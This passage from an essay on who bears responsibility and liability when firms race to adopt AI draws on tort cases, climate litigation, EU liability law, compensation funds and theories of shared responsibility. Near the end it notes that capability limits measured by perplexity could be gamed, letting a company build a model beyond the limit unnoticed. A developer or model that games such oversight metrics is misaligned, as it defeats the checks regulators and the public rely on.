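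Lee separates blame from control. He denies that anyone controls technology, but thinks Facebook's users share the blame with Mark Zuckerberg for distorted elections. He says they even share the blame for the software's design, because a different design might have emerged if they had been willing to pay for it. This shows that users contributed, but it is less clear that they deserve blame, since few could have foreseen that using a free website would affect an election. The company was in a much better position to find out.

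Whether the outcome can be reversed also affects what people are responsible for. While only five firms have adopted, anyone who could organise an agreement or impose a limit can still prevent the loss, and their blame grows the longer they knowingly fail to try. Once a sixth firm adopts, nobody can have a duty to prevent the loss, but the firms may still owe the people they harmed an explanation and help in coping with the consequences.

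This makes some decisions more serious than they look on a balance sheet. A hospital that installs diagnostic software and keeps its pathologists can stop using the software next year. If it later dismisses the last pathologist who can work without the software, it may save no more money than it did by dismissing the first, but it no longer has anyone who could take over if it stopped using the software. Its managers need a better reason for that dismissal than for the earlier ones.

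The same reasoning applies to parties that adopt nothing. Suppose a government knew where the threshold was and could have limited the number of adopters to five, but did nothing. It never bought an AI system, so it was not one of the firms that jointly caused the loss. But it had control over the joint result, which none of the ten firms had, so it may bear more responsibility than any of them.

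## Legal liability for harm caused by many parties

People who suffer a loss usually want somebody to pay for it, whether or not anybody controlled it. Courts have long had to decide who pays when several parties cause one harm, and they can often do this without settling how much blame each deserves.

### Three ways to divide the bill

In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired towards another man, and a shot hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell whose gun it came from. An injured person normally has to prove who caused the injury, which would have left this man with nothing. The court instead required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot. Neither could, so they were jointly and severally liable, meaning the victim could collect the full amount from either.

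A party that pays the full amount can usually recover part of it from the others, but it bears the shares of any that are bankrupt or have disappeared. Under proportional liability, by contrast, each party pays only for its own share of the harm, which a court may measure by how much the party contributed or how badly it behaved. The victim does not recover the shares of parties that cannot pay.

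Market-share liability comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Between 1941 and 1971, drug companies sold the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriages. Judith Sindell's mother took it while pregnant, and Sindell later developed a tumour that she blamed on the drug. She alleged that the companies knew or should have known that DES could cause cancer. But about 200 companies had made it, all to the same formula, and she could not identify which one had made the pills her mother took.

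The rule for the two hunters did not quite fit, because one of the hunters had certainly fired the shot, whereas all five companies in Sindell's appeal might have been innocent of her injury. The court decided that if she sued the makers of a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken, each company would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its share of the market. A company could avoid liability by proving that it had not made the pills, as one had already done by showing that it started making DES only after Sindell was born.

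The judges reasoned that careless companies should bear the cost rather than an innocent victim, and that companies could insure themselves and spread the cost among their customers. If many daughters sued, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Justice Richardson, who dissented, objected that a company might have to pay even if it very probably had nothing to do with the injury. He also complained that nobody knew what a "substantial" share was. The Supreme Court of California later decided that 10 percent was not enough, and in 1988 it confirmed that no company had to pay more than its own share.

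Suppose the loss of 70 in the threshold version of the ten-firm example fell on outsiders, such as former employees and the shops where they spent their wages. All ten firms have adopted AI, but they are no longer the same size. One has 30 percent of the market. It also automated more than its rivals, so a court finds that it contributed 40 percent of the harm.

| Rule | Most that outsiders can collect from the large firm | Its final cost if every firm can pay | Its final cost if the other nine are bankrupt | Outsiders' unpaid loss if the other nine are bankrupt |
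|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | 70 | 28 | 70 | 0 |
| Proportional | 28 | 28 | 28 | 42 |
| Market-share | 21 | 21 | 21 | 49 |

Making a firm pay 70 when it contributed 40 percent of the harm may seem harsh, but it is defensible because somebody has to bear the bankrupt firms' shares, and the outsiders contributed nothing to the harm.

Market-share liability is the least suitable of the three rules here. It suits cases like DES, where each victim was injured by one company's pills but did not know which company's. The outsiders know exactly which firms adopted AI, but they cannot say that one firm harmed some of them and another firm harmed the rest, because it took at least six adoptions to harm anybody. The large firm's 30 percent is therefore not an estimate of the harm it did.

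Liability could also change whether firms adopt AI. Suppose again that the ten firms are equal and each gains 3 by adopting, but that adopters must split the outsiders' loss equally. If all ten adopt, each pays 7 and ends at −4. A firm that refuses pays nothing, so every firm would rather refuse. The only stable outcome is for exactly five firms to adopt. They keep their gains, and a sixth would stay out because it would have to pay about 11.67.

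But this works only if firms expect to pay. If each firm puts its chance of having to pay below three in seven, or about 43 percent, its expected bill when all ten adopt is less than the 3 it gains. Universal adoption is then stable again, and the outsiders lose 70.

### Copying a rival is not a joint plan

Sindell also argued that the drug companies had acted together, because they relied on one another's tests and copied one another's marketing. That would have made each company liable for her whole injury. The court rejected this argument because companies in every industry learn from their competitors, and if that counted as a joint plan, almost any manufacturer would be liable for its whole industry's defective products. A firm that adopts AI because its rivals have done so is also following competitors, so under this reasoning it would probably not be liable for the harm they cause.

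In a 1972 case that the Supreme Court of California discussed, a federal court in New York went further. Thirteen children had been injured by exploding blasting caps, and nobody knew who had made the caps. The children sued six companies that made nearly all the blasting caps in the United States and had left some of their safety work to a trade association. The court thought these companies might have jointly controlled the risk, but it warned that a rule that was fair for five or ten producers could be unreasonable for an industry of countless small ones.

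Ten firms that let a trade association decide how many staff should remain able to work without AI might therefore be jointly liable if that number proved too low. This risk could lead their lawyers to advise keeping the subject off the association's agenda, even though a trade association is one of the few places where rivals could organise to limit a shared harm.

### One emitter among many

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, Peru, below a glacial lake. A flood from the lake killed several thousand people in 1941. Lliuya argued that global warming was melting the glacier above the lake and making another flood more likely. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for a share of the cost of protecting his house. The share matched what he said was RWE's part of the world's industrial carbon dioxide emissions, which he later put at 0.38 percent.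 This came to about €17,000, according to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*.

A lower court dismissed the claim, partly because the danger would still exist if RWE had emitted nothing. The Oberlandesgericht Hamm (2025), a regional appeal court, disagreed with this reasoning. It first decided that Lliuya would have a valid claim if everything he alleged were true.

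According to Lliuya, every fraction of a degree of warming melts more ice. The flood danger might still have existed without RWE's emissions, but it would have been smaller, so the emissions were a necessary condition of the danger in its actual form. This met the but-for test. The same reasoning would work in the additive version of the ten-firm example, where each adoption makes the loss bigger. It would fail in the threshold version when all ten firms adopt, and a court would then need something like the NESS test to hold any of them liable.

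RWE also argued that its share was too small to matter. The judges replied that they had to compare it with other emitters' shares. The largest emitter in the world accounted for less than 3.6 percent, and RWE ranked 23rd on a list of the 81 largest. This reasoning does not let everyone sue everyone else, because RWE emitted about 16 million times as much carbon dioxide in a single year as the average German.

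If courts treated AI in the same way, a bookkeeper who dismissed three people would not be liable, but a company that dismissed thousands could not defend itself by pointing out that the national workforce is much larger.

The judges also rejected the argument that RWE could not have foreseen the danger. They thought a well-informed energy producer could have recognised it by the mid-1960s, and that a company of RWE's size has to keep up with the science in its field. It did not matter that subsidiaries ran the power stations, because RWE controlled them. Lliuya did not have to sue the other emitters.

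It made no difference that RWE's emissions were legal. The claim rested on a section of the German Civil Code that protects owners against interference with their property. Liability under that section depends on whether the owner has to tolerate the interference, and a permit to run a power station does not oblige a homeowner in Peru to tolerate flooding.

Lliuya still lost. Court-appointed experts put the chance of a flood reaching his house within 30 years at about 1 percent, which was too low to count as an imminent threat. He wanted the court to multiply this figure by two to four because climate change would make the mountains less stable. The judges thought that the experts had already allowed for climate change and that even the higher figure would not have been enough.

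As a result, the court never had to decide whether RWE's emissions had endangered the house. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *A German Court Goes Green* (2025) notes that the court's remarks on liability are not binding, and RWE (2025) described the case as a failed attempt to set a precedent. Other courts may still find the reasoning persuasive. Columbia Law School describes a similar case in Switzerland, in which four residents of an Indonesian island are suing the cement company Holcim over its 0.42 percent share of emissions.

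The reasoning may be harder to apply to layoffs than to carbon dioxide. In 1987 Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected a forest owner's claim over damage from air pollution, partly because it was impossible to trace the damage to particular polluters. The judges in Hamm distinguished that case because acid rain falls wherever the wind takes it, whereas carbon dioxide mixes evenly in the atmosphere, so it makes no difference where a company emits it. Layoffs, like acid rain, have uneven effects. A café beside a call centre may know which layoffs lost it customers, but a shop that sells clothes online to the whole country probably will not.

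### One state among many

Two months after the judgment in Hamm, the International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) addressed a similar question about governments. The United Nations General Assembly had asked what international law requires states to do about climate change, and what the legal consequences are if they fail. The court's answer was unanimous, but it is an advisory opinion, so it is not binding.

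The court found that states have a duty to take appropriate care to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state acts wrongfully by breaching this duty, not simply by emitting greenhouse gases. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) notes that a state can breach it by failing to regulate private companies. A government can therefore be responsible even if it owns no power stations.

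The International Court of Justice rejected some states' argument that the ordinary rules of state responsibility did not work for a harm to which every country contributes. It thought that scientists could work out each state's contribution to global emissions, and that an injured state could hold one state responsible without pursuing all the others.

Getting compensation is harder. As a University of Auckland commentary explains, an injured state must show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and its own loss. It has to link the damage to human emissions, and those emissions to a particular state or group of states. The court accepted that this connection is weaker than for local pollution, but said it has to be judged case by case and is not impossible to prove. It did not find any particular state responsible or set a formula for dividing compensation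 among states.

A state can thus be responsible for breaching its duty even if nobody can prove what damage the breach caused. Such a rule would be useful for competitive AI adoption, where the damage is hard to trace. But the court could rely on climate treaties and a long-established duty to prevent environmental harm to other countries. There is no comparable duty to stop companies from making a society too dependent on AI.

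### Europe's rules for defective software

The European Union has rewritten its law on defective products with software in mind. Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

The new directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but exempts free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. The developer of a defective AI system is liable as its manufacturer, and so is the maker of a defective component. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control also counts as a manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a victim can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in Europe. Warehousing companies, distributors and online platforms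 can also be liable in some circumstances.

A victim has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. If the technology makes a defect or causal link too hard to prove, a court can presume it when it seems likely. When several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable.

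These rules close part of the gap that Matthias described. Courts judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. If an adaptive lift learned to close its doors on people, its manufacturer could hardly escape liability by saying that nobody had programmed it to do so. Manufacturers may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states can restrict this defence.

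The executive who missed his meeting would get nothing under the directive, because it does not cover purely financial losses. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data, except for property and data used only for work.

A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue under national laws that require proof of fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had been careless, courts could also have presumed, in some cases, that this carelessness led to the AI system's harmful output. The directive would have applied to companies that use AI as well as those that make it.

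In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year. Businesses had complained that the proposal would add another layer of rules on top of the product liability directive and the EU's AI Act. As a result of the withdrawal, victims who want to sue a careless user of AI depend on national law, which varies by country.

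### Why competitive adoption is hard to sue over

Neither directive would have done much to help people harmed by competitive adoption. The product liability directive covers harm from defective products, but the ten firms' AI systems all work as intended. It is also aimed mainly at companies that make or sell products, and the ten firms are only users. The withdrawn proposal would have covered users, but only if they had been at fault.

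Most of the harm is financial, and courts are often reluctant to compensate people for financial losses alone. In an English case from 1973, *Spartan Steel v. Martin*, workmen carelessly cut a power cable and stopped a steel factory for the night. The owners recovered the value of the metal spoiled in the furnace and the profit they would have made on it, but nothing for the metal they could have melted if the power had stayed on. One of the judges' worries was that a single power cut could produce an enormous number of claims, and a general fall in spending could produce far more.

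Harming other people by competing with them is also lawful. If a better bakery opens across the street and yours closes, you have no claim against its owner, and a market could hardly work otherwise. The judgment in Hamm shows that lawful conduct can sometimes lead to liability, but Lliuya's claim was based on a house he owned, and workers do not own their jobs, or shops their customers, in the same sense.

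Many of the people harmed by AI adoption will also have benefited from it. A man who loses his job to AI may still enjoy cheaper insurance and quicker medical results. This need not defeat his claim. Lliuya presumably benefits from industrial civilisation too, and nobody suggested that this would justify the loss of his house. But the benefits make the man's loss harder to calculate, because a court would have to estimate how well off he would have been if no firm had adopted AI.

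When the adopters are the ones harmed, their claims against each other may cancel out. In the original threshold version, each of the ten firms loses 7. If each were liable for a tenth of every other firm's loss, each would owe 0.7 to each of its nine rivals and be owed 0.7 by each of them.

If a firm that refused to adopt could recover its loss of 7 from the nine adopters, it would end at 0. A firm that adopts along with everyone else ends at −4, so refusing alone would then be the better choice. Existing law is unlikely to support such a claim, but the calculation suggests that compensating firms that hold back could be an effective way to encourage restraint.

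Losses of skills or political influence are even harder to bring to court. They are difficult to value in money, though courts already do this for pain and lost limbs. A bigger problem is that these losses are shared. If a government listens to its citizens less because it no longer needs their taxes, no citizen has lost noticeably more than the rest, and courts usually require plaintiffs to show an injury of their own.

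The International Court of Justice decided that states owe their duties to protect the climate to the international community as a whole. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* explains that these include the duty to prevent significant harm to other countries. A state can therefore object to a breach even if it has suffered no special damage, although it cannot then claim compensation for itself.

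*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes strict liability offences, which do not require proof of fault, for AI developers that cause public harm or systemic risks. Criminal cases do not need an individual claimant, so prosecutors could act on behalf of everyone. But they would still have to show which developer caused the harm, and because a conviction would not require fault, the public would learn little from it about whether the developer deserves blame.

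### Paying without finding fault

If lawsuits are unsuitable, governments can collect the money in advance. The usual methods are levies, compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

A tax on AI adoption would be most effective in the additive version of the example, where a firm gains 2 by adopting and costs its nine rivals a total of 9. If the government charged 9 for each adoption, no firm would adopt. This is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which makes people pay for the harm they do to others.

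The threshold version is harder. If adopting still gains each firm 3 and the loss of 70 falls on outsiders, all ten firms would adopt despite a levy of 2, and the government would raise only 20 towards the loss. A levy of more than 3 would stop every firm, including the first five, which would have done no harm. A government that knew the threshold could sell five permits instead, but real governments do not know it. Taxing the firms more heavily afterwards would not cover the loss either, because their gains total only 30.

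Compulsory insurance could help with more ordinary harms. An insurer that expects to pay for a company's mistakes has good reason to check the company's AI systems and charge careless companies more. But liability insurance pays only when someone is legally liable, so it would not help the outsiders if the law gave them no claim. Insurers also rely on their customers not all having accidents at once, and a threshold loss would hit all ten firms' policies on the same day.

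Compensation for oil spills combines insurance with a shared fund. International conventions require the owner of an oil tanker to carry insurance and, with few exceptions, to pay for spills up to a limit, even if the owner was not careless. If the damage exceeds the limit, an international fund can pay more. Companies that receive oil by sea contribute to the fund according to how many tonnes they receive, so a company may help pay for a spill it had no part in.

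A fund for people harmed by AI adoption would need to base contributions on something other than tonnes. A levy on computing power would be fairly easy to collect, but it would fall equally on a hospital that uses AI to find tumours and an insurer that uses it to replace clerks. American unemployment insurance is a better model for layoffs. Employers pay a tax that generally rises if more of their former workers claim benefits, and a worker can claim without showing why the job disappeared or which rival started the trend.

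The main objection to all these arrangements is that they compensate victims without making anyone answer for the harm. A company pays its levy, the fund pays the victims, and no one has to explain why the company dismissed the last people who could have done the work without AI. Paying might even make companies feel entitled to do harm. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could buy. Lateness did not fall when the centres abolished the fine.

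The comparison is limited because the fine was small, and a firm could hardly treat a levy as a bargain if it cost more than the firm gained. Lawsuits also don't always produce explanations, since companies often settle without admitting anything. But the objection is right that paying for harm is separate from answering for it, and a fund that only pays will leave some victims dissatisfied.

New Zealand handles compensation and investigation separately. Since 1974, a public scheme has paid for accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return, injured people have mostly given up the right to sue for compensation. Patients who want an explanation from a doctor can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate and publish findings. They do not have to prove a financial loss, and the doctor cannot avoid an investigation because the scheme has already paid.

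Some losses would remain even if victims received money and an explanation. A fund could replace a dismissed pathologist's salary, but it would not give the hospital anyone who could work without the software. If the payments came from a state that no longer needed its citizens' labour, they might increase the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

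## Assigning responsibility in advance

A fund can pay a pathologist who has been dismissed, but someone has to act beforehand for the hospital to keep a pathologist. In a competitive market, this is usually nobody's job. Governments and companies could assign it to a particular person, so that the public would know whom to question if the loss happened anyway.

### Thompson's overseers

Even after Thompson applies his criteria for blaming individuals, some harms remain much larger than anyone's mistakes. Blaming whoever designed the organisation badly raises the problem of many hands again because, as Thompson points out, an organisation's structure is usually the work of many people over many years. Some of them have left, some knew about a defect but had no power to correct it, and others had the power but did not know about the defect.

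Thompson therefore proposes assigning responsibility for the future, which he calls prospective design responsibility. After a failure, investigators separate the mistakes individuals made from the defects in the organisation that made such mistakes likely. Designated overseers must then monitor the organisation's structure and correct its defects or recommend corrections. If they neglect this duty and another disaster follows, they are to blame for the neglect, however many other people helped cause the disaster. Thompson admits that this adds still more hands, but the overseers have precisely defined jobs.

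Thompson thinks overseers should be well informed, and independent enough that nobody can put undue pressure on them. These requirements conflict because, as he puts it, "Knowing more may require depending more." An official who hopes to work for an oil company is not independent of it. Yet the people who know most about a company have often worked there, and have friends who still tell them what is going on.

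The conflict is likely to be sharp in AI, because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems work for the companies that build them. A government could forbid inspectors to own shares in those companies or to join them soon after leaving their posts, but this might deter some of the best candidates.

### Two investigations

Thompson examines three American disasters and the commissions that investigated them. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, Congress created a commission with ten members from both parties. The members deliberately blamed no individual in their 567-page report. One of the chairs later explained that a list of culprits would have "blown the commission apart".

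The most prominent failure in the report was a "failure of imagination". Thompson objects that nobody can redesign a government office on the advice that everyone should be more imaginative. Investigators have to ask what each person did to tell individual mistakes from flaws in how an office is set up. For example, the counterterrorism adviser Richard Clarke complained that Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, had not taken the threat seriously. Clarke also had less direct access to President Bush than he had had to President Clinton. Rice may have ignored good advice, which would be her mistake, or Clarke's office may have been too far from the president for his advice to get through, in which case the government needed to change the office.

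The commission recommended giving clear responsibility to one person, a director of national intelligence. But the director never received the authority over budgets and staff that the job required. It would be unfair to blame overseers for defects they have no power to correct.

The commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill came closer to what Thompson wants. Its seven members were more expert and less partisan, and they traced the explosion to identifiable mistakes, many of which had saved the companies time and money. They also faulted the government's oversight, which several agencies shared without any of them having overall authority. The main agency had to both encourage and regulate drilling, and the government later split it into three.

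Thompson thinks the split was right but not enough, because expert regulators tend to share backgrounds and friends with the people they regulate. He favours adding a council of citizens, who would care more about the people a spill would harm and be readier to challenge experts. Neither body would be above the other, so they wouldn't need a third to oversee them, but they would need rules for settling disagreements. Thompson adds in his 2014 article that the investigators should also have to answer for how they do their work.

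### Rating agencies that competed for clients

Of the three cases, the financial crisis that began in 2007 most resembles competitive AI adoption, because rivalry between companies helped cause it. Banks had bundled risky home loans into securities and sold them to investors. Most investors could not judge these securities themselves, so they relied on credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which gave some of the riskiest securities their highest rating.

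The bank that sold a security chose and paid the agency that rated it. An agency that gave an honest low rating would soon lose that client, and probably others. Rating such securities brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before the collapse.

Thompson argues that the agencies had a choice. Some of their analysts knew they were giving high ratings to nearly worthless securities, and the agencies could have lowered the ratings earlier. But if the executives had been replaced, their successors would have faced the same pressure from the banks.

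The commission that Congress appointed to investigate the crisis split along party lines over who was mainly to blame. The majority named so many culprits that dissenting members complained, "When everything is important, nothing is." The dissenters themselves mostly blamed impersonal forces, such as a worldwide credit bubble. But both sides agreed that the rating agencies had contributed significantly to the crisis. Thompson thinks the commission's report still helps show what went wrong and what could be changed.

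Congress had already tried to improve the ratings in 2006 by giving the financial regulator more authority over the agencies, but it barred the regulator from examining the substance of the ratings or the methods behind them. The agencies supported this law. After the crisis, Congress created a new office to supervise the agencies, with the power to impose fines, but banks continued to choose and pay their own raters.

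Thompson prefers a proposal that the Senate adopted and Congress then dropped from the final law. An independent board would have assigned an agency to each new security, based on the agencies' competence and past performance. The bank would have paid the assigned agency whether or not it liked the rating. Agencies could still have competed for work, but by being accurate instead of by pleasing banks. The board would not have rated anything itself, so it would not have duplicated the agencies' work. It would have kept a record of its choices, so investigators could have found out who kept choosing a careless agency.

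This would have meant that no agency had to lose business by being the only honest one. Governments could treat the testing of AI systems the same way. Outside testers have a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays them, and a board that assigned the testers would remove that reason.

An overseer could also help the ten firms in the threshold version of the example. It would need to monitor whether enough staff and suppliers remained for the firms to work without AI, and it would need the power to stop a sixth firm from adopting. If a sixth firm adopted because the overseer neglected to check, the overseer would be to blame. The firms would still have to answer for their own choices, just as a driver who speeds is still at fault even if the police should have stopped him.

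But nobody has the authority to appoint such an overseer for rival governments.

### Young on shared responsibility

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought people could share responsibility for a problem before anyone had the authority to solve it. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses the example of sweatshops. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes through an importer, which dealt with a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which organised many small factories. Some of the work went to people sewing at home.

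Everyone in such a chain can cite competition as an excuse. Factory owners say they would go out of business if they paid more, because others would undercut them. Governments of poor countries say the factories would go elsewhere if they enforced their labour laws.

Young thinks we should still blame managers who break the law or mistreat workers, and officials who let them. She calls this the liability model of responsibility, in which we identify culprits and treat what they did as a departure from normal conditions. But in the clothing industry, the normal conditions are a large part of the problem. If campaigners get one factory closed, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

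She therefore adds a social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame for it. They can fulfil this responsibility only by acting with others, for instance by supporting a union or campaigning for a law, because one shopper who stops buying the clothes changes almost nothing. Workers in the factories share the responsibility too, though Young does not blame them for their mistreatment. She thinks they have the strongest interest in ending it and know things that outsiders do not.

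Godoy (2013), in *Reconceiving Responsibility*, reports that in her later book Young makes each party's share of this responsibility depend on its power, privilege, interest and collective ability. A large retailer has power over its suppliers. A wealthy shopper is privileged, and can afford higher prices more easily than a poor one. The workers have the greatest interest in change, and a union has collective ability because its members are already organised.

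Young's model does not fit every case of competitive adoption. It addresses structural injustice, by which she means that a system exposes large groups of people to domination or deprivation while giving others power or plenty. This does not describe ten equal firms that make one another poorer, but it may well describe the situation of clerks who lose their livelihoods while shareholders grow rich, or of citizens whose government no longer needs them.

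Godoy worries that well-off outsiders could take charge of other people's problems without asking them. In the 1990s, he writes, an international ban on child labour in farms and textile factories left many children without an income, and some turned to sex work or more dangerous jobs. He concludes that nobody should presume to be responsible for an injustice unless everyone involved acknowledges it. This goes too far, because a company could then escape responsibility by refusing to acknowledge it. But reformers should still ask the people they mean to help. Clerks whose jobs are at risk might prefer retraining or shorter hours to a ban on the software.

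Another objection is that people can have a duty to end an injustice without taking part in it. *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* gives the example of people who neither buy sex from children nor profit from the trade, but who might still have a responsibility to fight it. This seems right, and it explains how a government that never bought an AI system could still be responsible for failing to limit adoption.

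### Should failing to act carry blame?

Young died in 2006 and left *Responsibility for Justice* unfinished. In her foreword to the published book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected to the way Young separates responsibility from blame.

Suppose we tell a company director that she shares a responsibility to reform her industry, and she does nothing for five years. If this responsibility concerns only the future, all we can say to her is that she should start now, and the same would be true after twenty years. Nussbaum thinks that once the time to act has passed, people are to blame for not having acted.

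Young's reason for not blaming people is largely practical. People who feel accused look for excuses or for somebody else to accuse, and when thousands have contributed to a problem, both are easy to find. This is a good reason for campaigners to be tactful, but the director may still deserve blame even if telling her so would not be useful.

A defender of Young could add that her model leaves people free to decide how to help, so it is often unclear whether someone has failed. A shopper who ignores one campaign may be working hard for another. This reply applies less well to a director who knew about the problem and voted against every proposal to deal with it.

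Thompson's approach can make failures easier to identify. If the director's duty is to "help to reform the industry", it is too vague for anyone to know when she has broken it, whereas a duty to "report to the board by June on whether we could still work without this software" is specific enough to check. A vague shared responsibility can therefore be a reason to assign precise individual ones, and people who block every attempt to do so may also deserve blame.

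### Responsibility before control

Van de Poel and Sand (2023) argue in *Responsibility beyond Control* that a duty to see to something does not require complete control over it. This addresses the objection that it is unfair to make anyone responsible for a result that nobody controls. The director of a bus company is responsible for the safety of its passengers, although she cannot prevent a storm or a terrorist attack. She needs a way to keep them safe in normal circumstances, such as hiring qualified drivers and having the buses inspected, and she has to check that it is working. Similarly, an overseer of AI adoption would not have to guarantee that no industry ever became too dependent on AI.

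Van de Poel and Sand also think people can take responsibility for things they have no control over yet, as long as they can reasonably expect to gain enough control by trying. They imagine a woman who worries about dangerous traffic in her neighbourhood. She cannot install traffic lights or lower the speed limit, but she can organise her neighbours or run for the city council. She takes on the responsibility first, and then looks for the means to fulfil it.

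We usually see doing this as admirable but not required. Van de Poel and Sand suggest that it can become a duty, depending on how serious and urgent the problem is, whether the person has or could acquire unusual abilities to deal with it, and how closely the person is connected to it. Someone who is partly to blame for a problem is especially closely connected to it.

The leading AI developers meet all these conditions if their own warnings are correct. They describe the danger as grave and near, they understand the technology better than almost anyone else, and they are building it. So it is not enough for them to say that no company controls the race. They may have a duty to help create the means of controlling it, such as ways for outsiders to check what each company is doing.

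Taking responsibility can also go wrong. Van de Poel and Sand compare it to making a promise, which can conflict with duties a person already has. They also warn that gaining control over one risk can create others, as geoengineering to cool the climate might. A developer that felt responsible for the whole world's use of AI might conclude that it should defeat its rivals and set the rules itself. It would do better to help a public body gain that control.

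### Dividing the work

Young's four considerations help decide who should do the most about competitive adoption, and Thompson's approach turns the answer into specific duties. The duties below are examples.

| Party | Why it shares responsibility | A duty to assign in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | They decide what their systems can do, and profit from selling them. | A board member arranges independent tests and publishes the results. |
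| Adopting firms | They decide which staff and skills to keep. | A director checks each year whether the firm could work without AI. |
| Investors | They profit from adoption and can vote on directors. | A pension fund's trustee asks for the results of these checks before voting. |
| Regulators | They have authority over many firms at once. | An official monitors how many firms in an industry could still go back. |
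| States | They can pass laws and negotiate with rivals. | A minister reports to parliament on both. |
| Users and workers | They have a strong interest in the result, but little power unless they organise. | A union officer collects reports of harm and takes them to the regulator. |

These duties depend on one another. A director can find out whether her own firm could go back to working without AI, but not whether there would be enough trained people if every firm tried at once. A regulator can work that out only if firms report their results honestly. A minister who gives the regulator too few staff to read the reports bears much of the blame if it misses a warning.

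The duties should also be lighter for those with less power. The owner of a small bookkeeping firm could reasonably spend an afternoon a year on such a check, while a large bank should run a proper test.

Investors who own shares in competing companies, as many pension funds do, may have reason to help. In the additive version of the example, a firm gains 2 by adopting, but the ten firms together lose 7. An investor who owned a tenth of every firm would therefore lose 0.7 each time one adopted, and would want all ten to hold back. But shareholders who can persuade rivals to hold back on AI might also persuade them not to cut prices, so regulators would have to watch the investors too.

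### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries who should deal with 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

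One of the 24 risks was loss of human agency, which includes people handing key decisions to AI and losing the ability to shape their own lives. The experts assessed only risks they knew about, and 127 claimed expertise in this one. The experts rated how responsible each of seven groups was for addressing a risk, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("primarily").

Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, grouped together in the study, received 4 or 5 for most of them. Members of the public and others affected by AI received 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts thought this group and AI users were the most vulnerable. These figures describe the general pattern across the risks and are not specific to loss of human agency.

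The ratings show whom experts expect to act, but they don't establish who has a duty to. Each rating also combined whether a group ought to lead, whether it has the skills and resources, and how far it contributes to the harm, so a developer and a regulator could both receive a 5 for different reasons. The seven groups did not include investors. Of the experts, 79 percent were from Europe or North America, and people elsewhere might divide the work differently.

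Saeri and colleagues worry that developers and governments, the two groups with the highest ratings, could fail together. Competition gives developers a reason to neglect safety and to press governments for weaker rules. If many other groups also share some responsibility, each may leave the work to the rest. Saeri and colleagues therefore want developers and governments to keep the main responsibility, with others providing extra protection.

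The experts put the chance that competition between developers or states would lead to a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 percent if nobody did anything new to prevent it, and at about 7 percent if companies and governments made practical, affordable efforts. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses of over $100 billion. The experts were not asked which efforts would work.

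### Who would be to blame under the proposals of late 2026?

In November 2026, company leaders and politicians made several proposals for controlling advanced AI. One way to compare them is to ask who would be to blame if the race continued anyway.

Responsibility would be clearest under the legislation that Anthropic's Dario Amodei outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Leading developers would have to assess the risks of their models, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block dangerous training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Managers would be at fault if their company skipped an assessment, and officials would be at fault if they ignored an alarming one.

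But these duties would apply only to leading developers. If ten insurers each replaced their clerks with a model that had passed every test, and customers and skills disappeared as a result, nobody would have neglected a duty under the law.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Blaming a company for breaking this rule would require a reliable measure of ability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If Kaplan is right,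 a company could build a model well beyond the limit while its perplexity score stayed within it.

Blaming anyone would be much harder under the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies signed it, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company that refused a test could say it had not thought the test appropriate.

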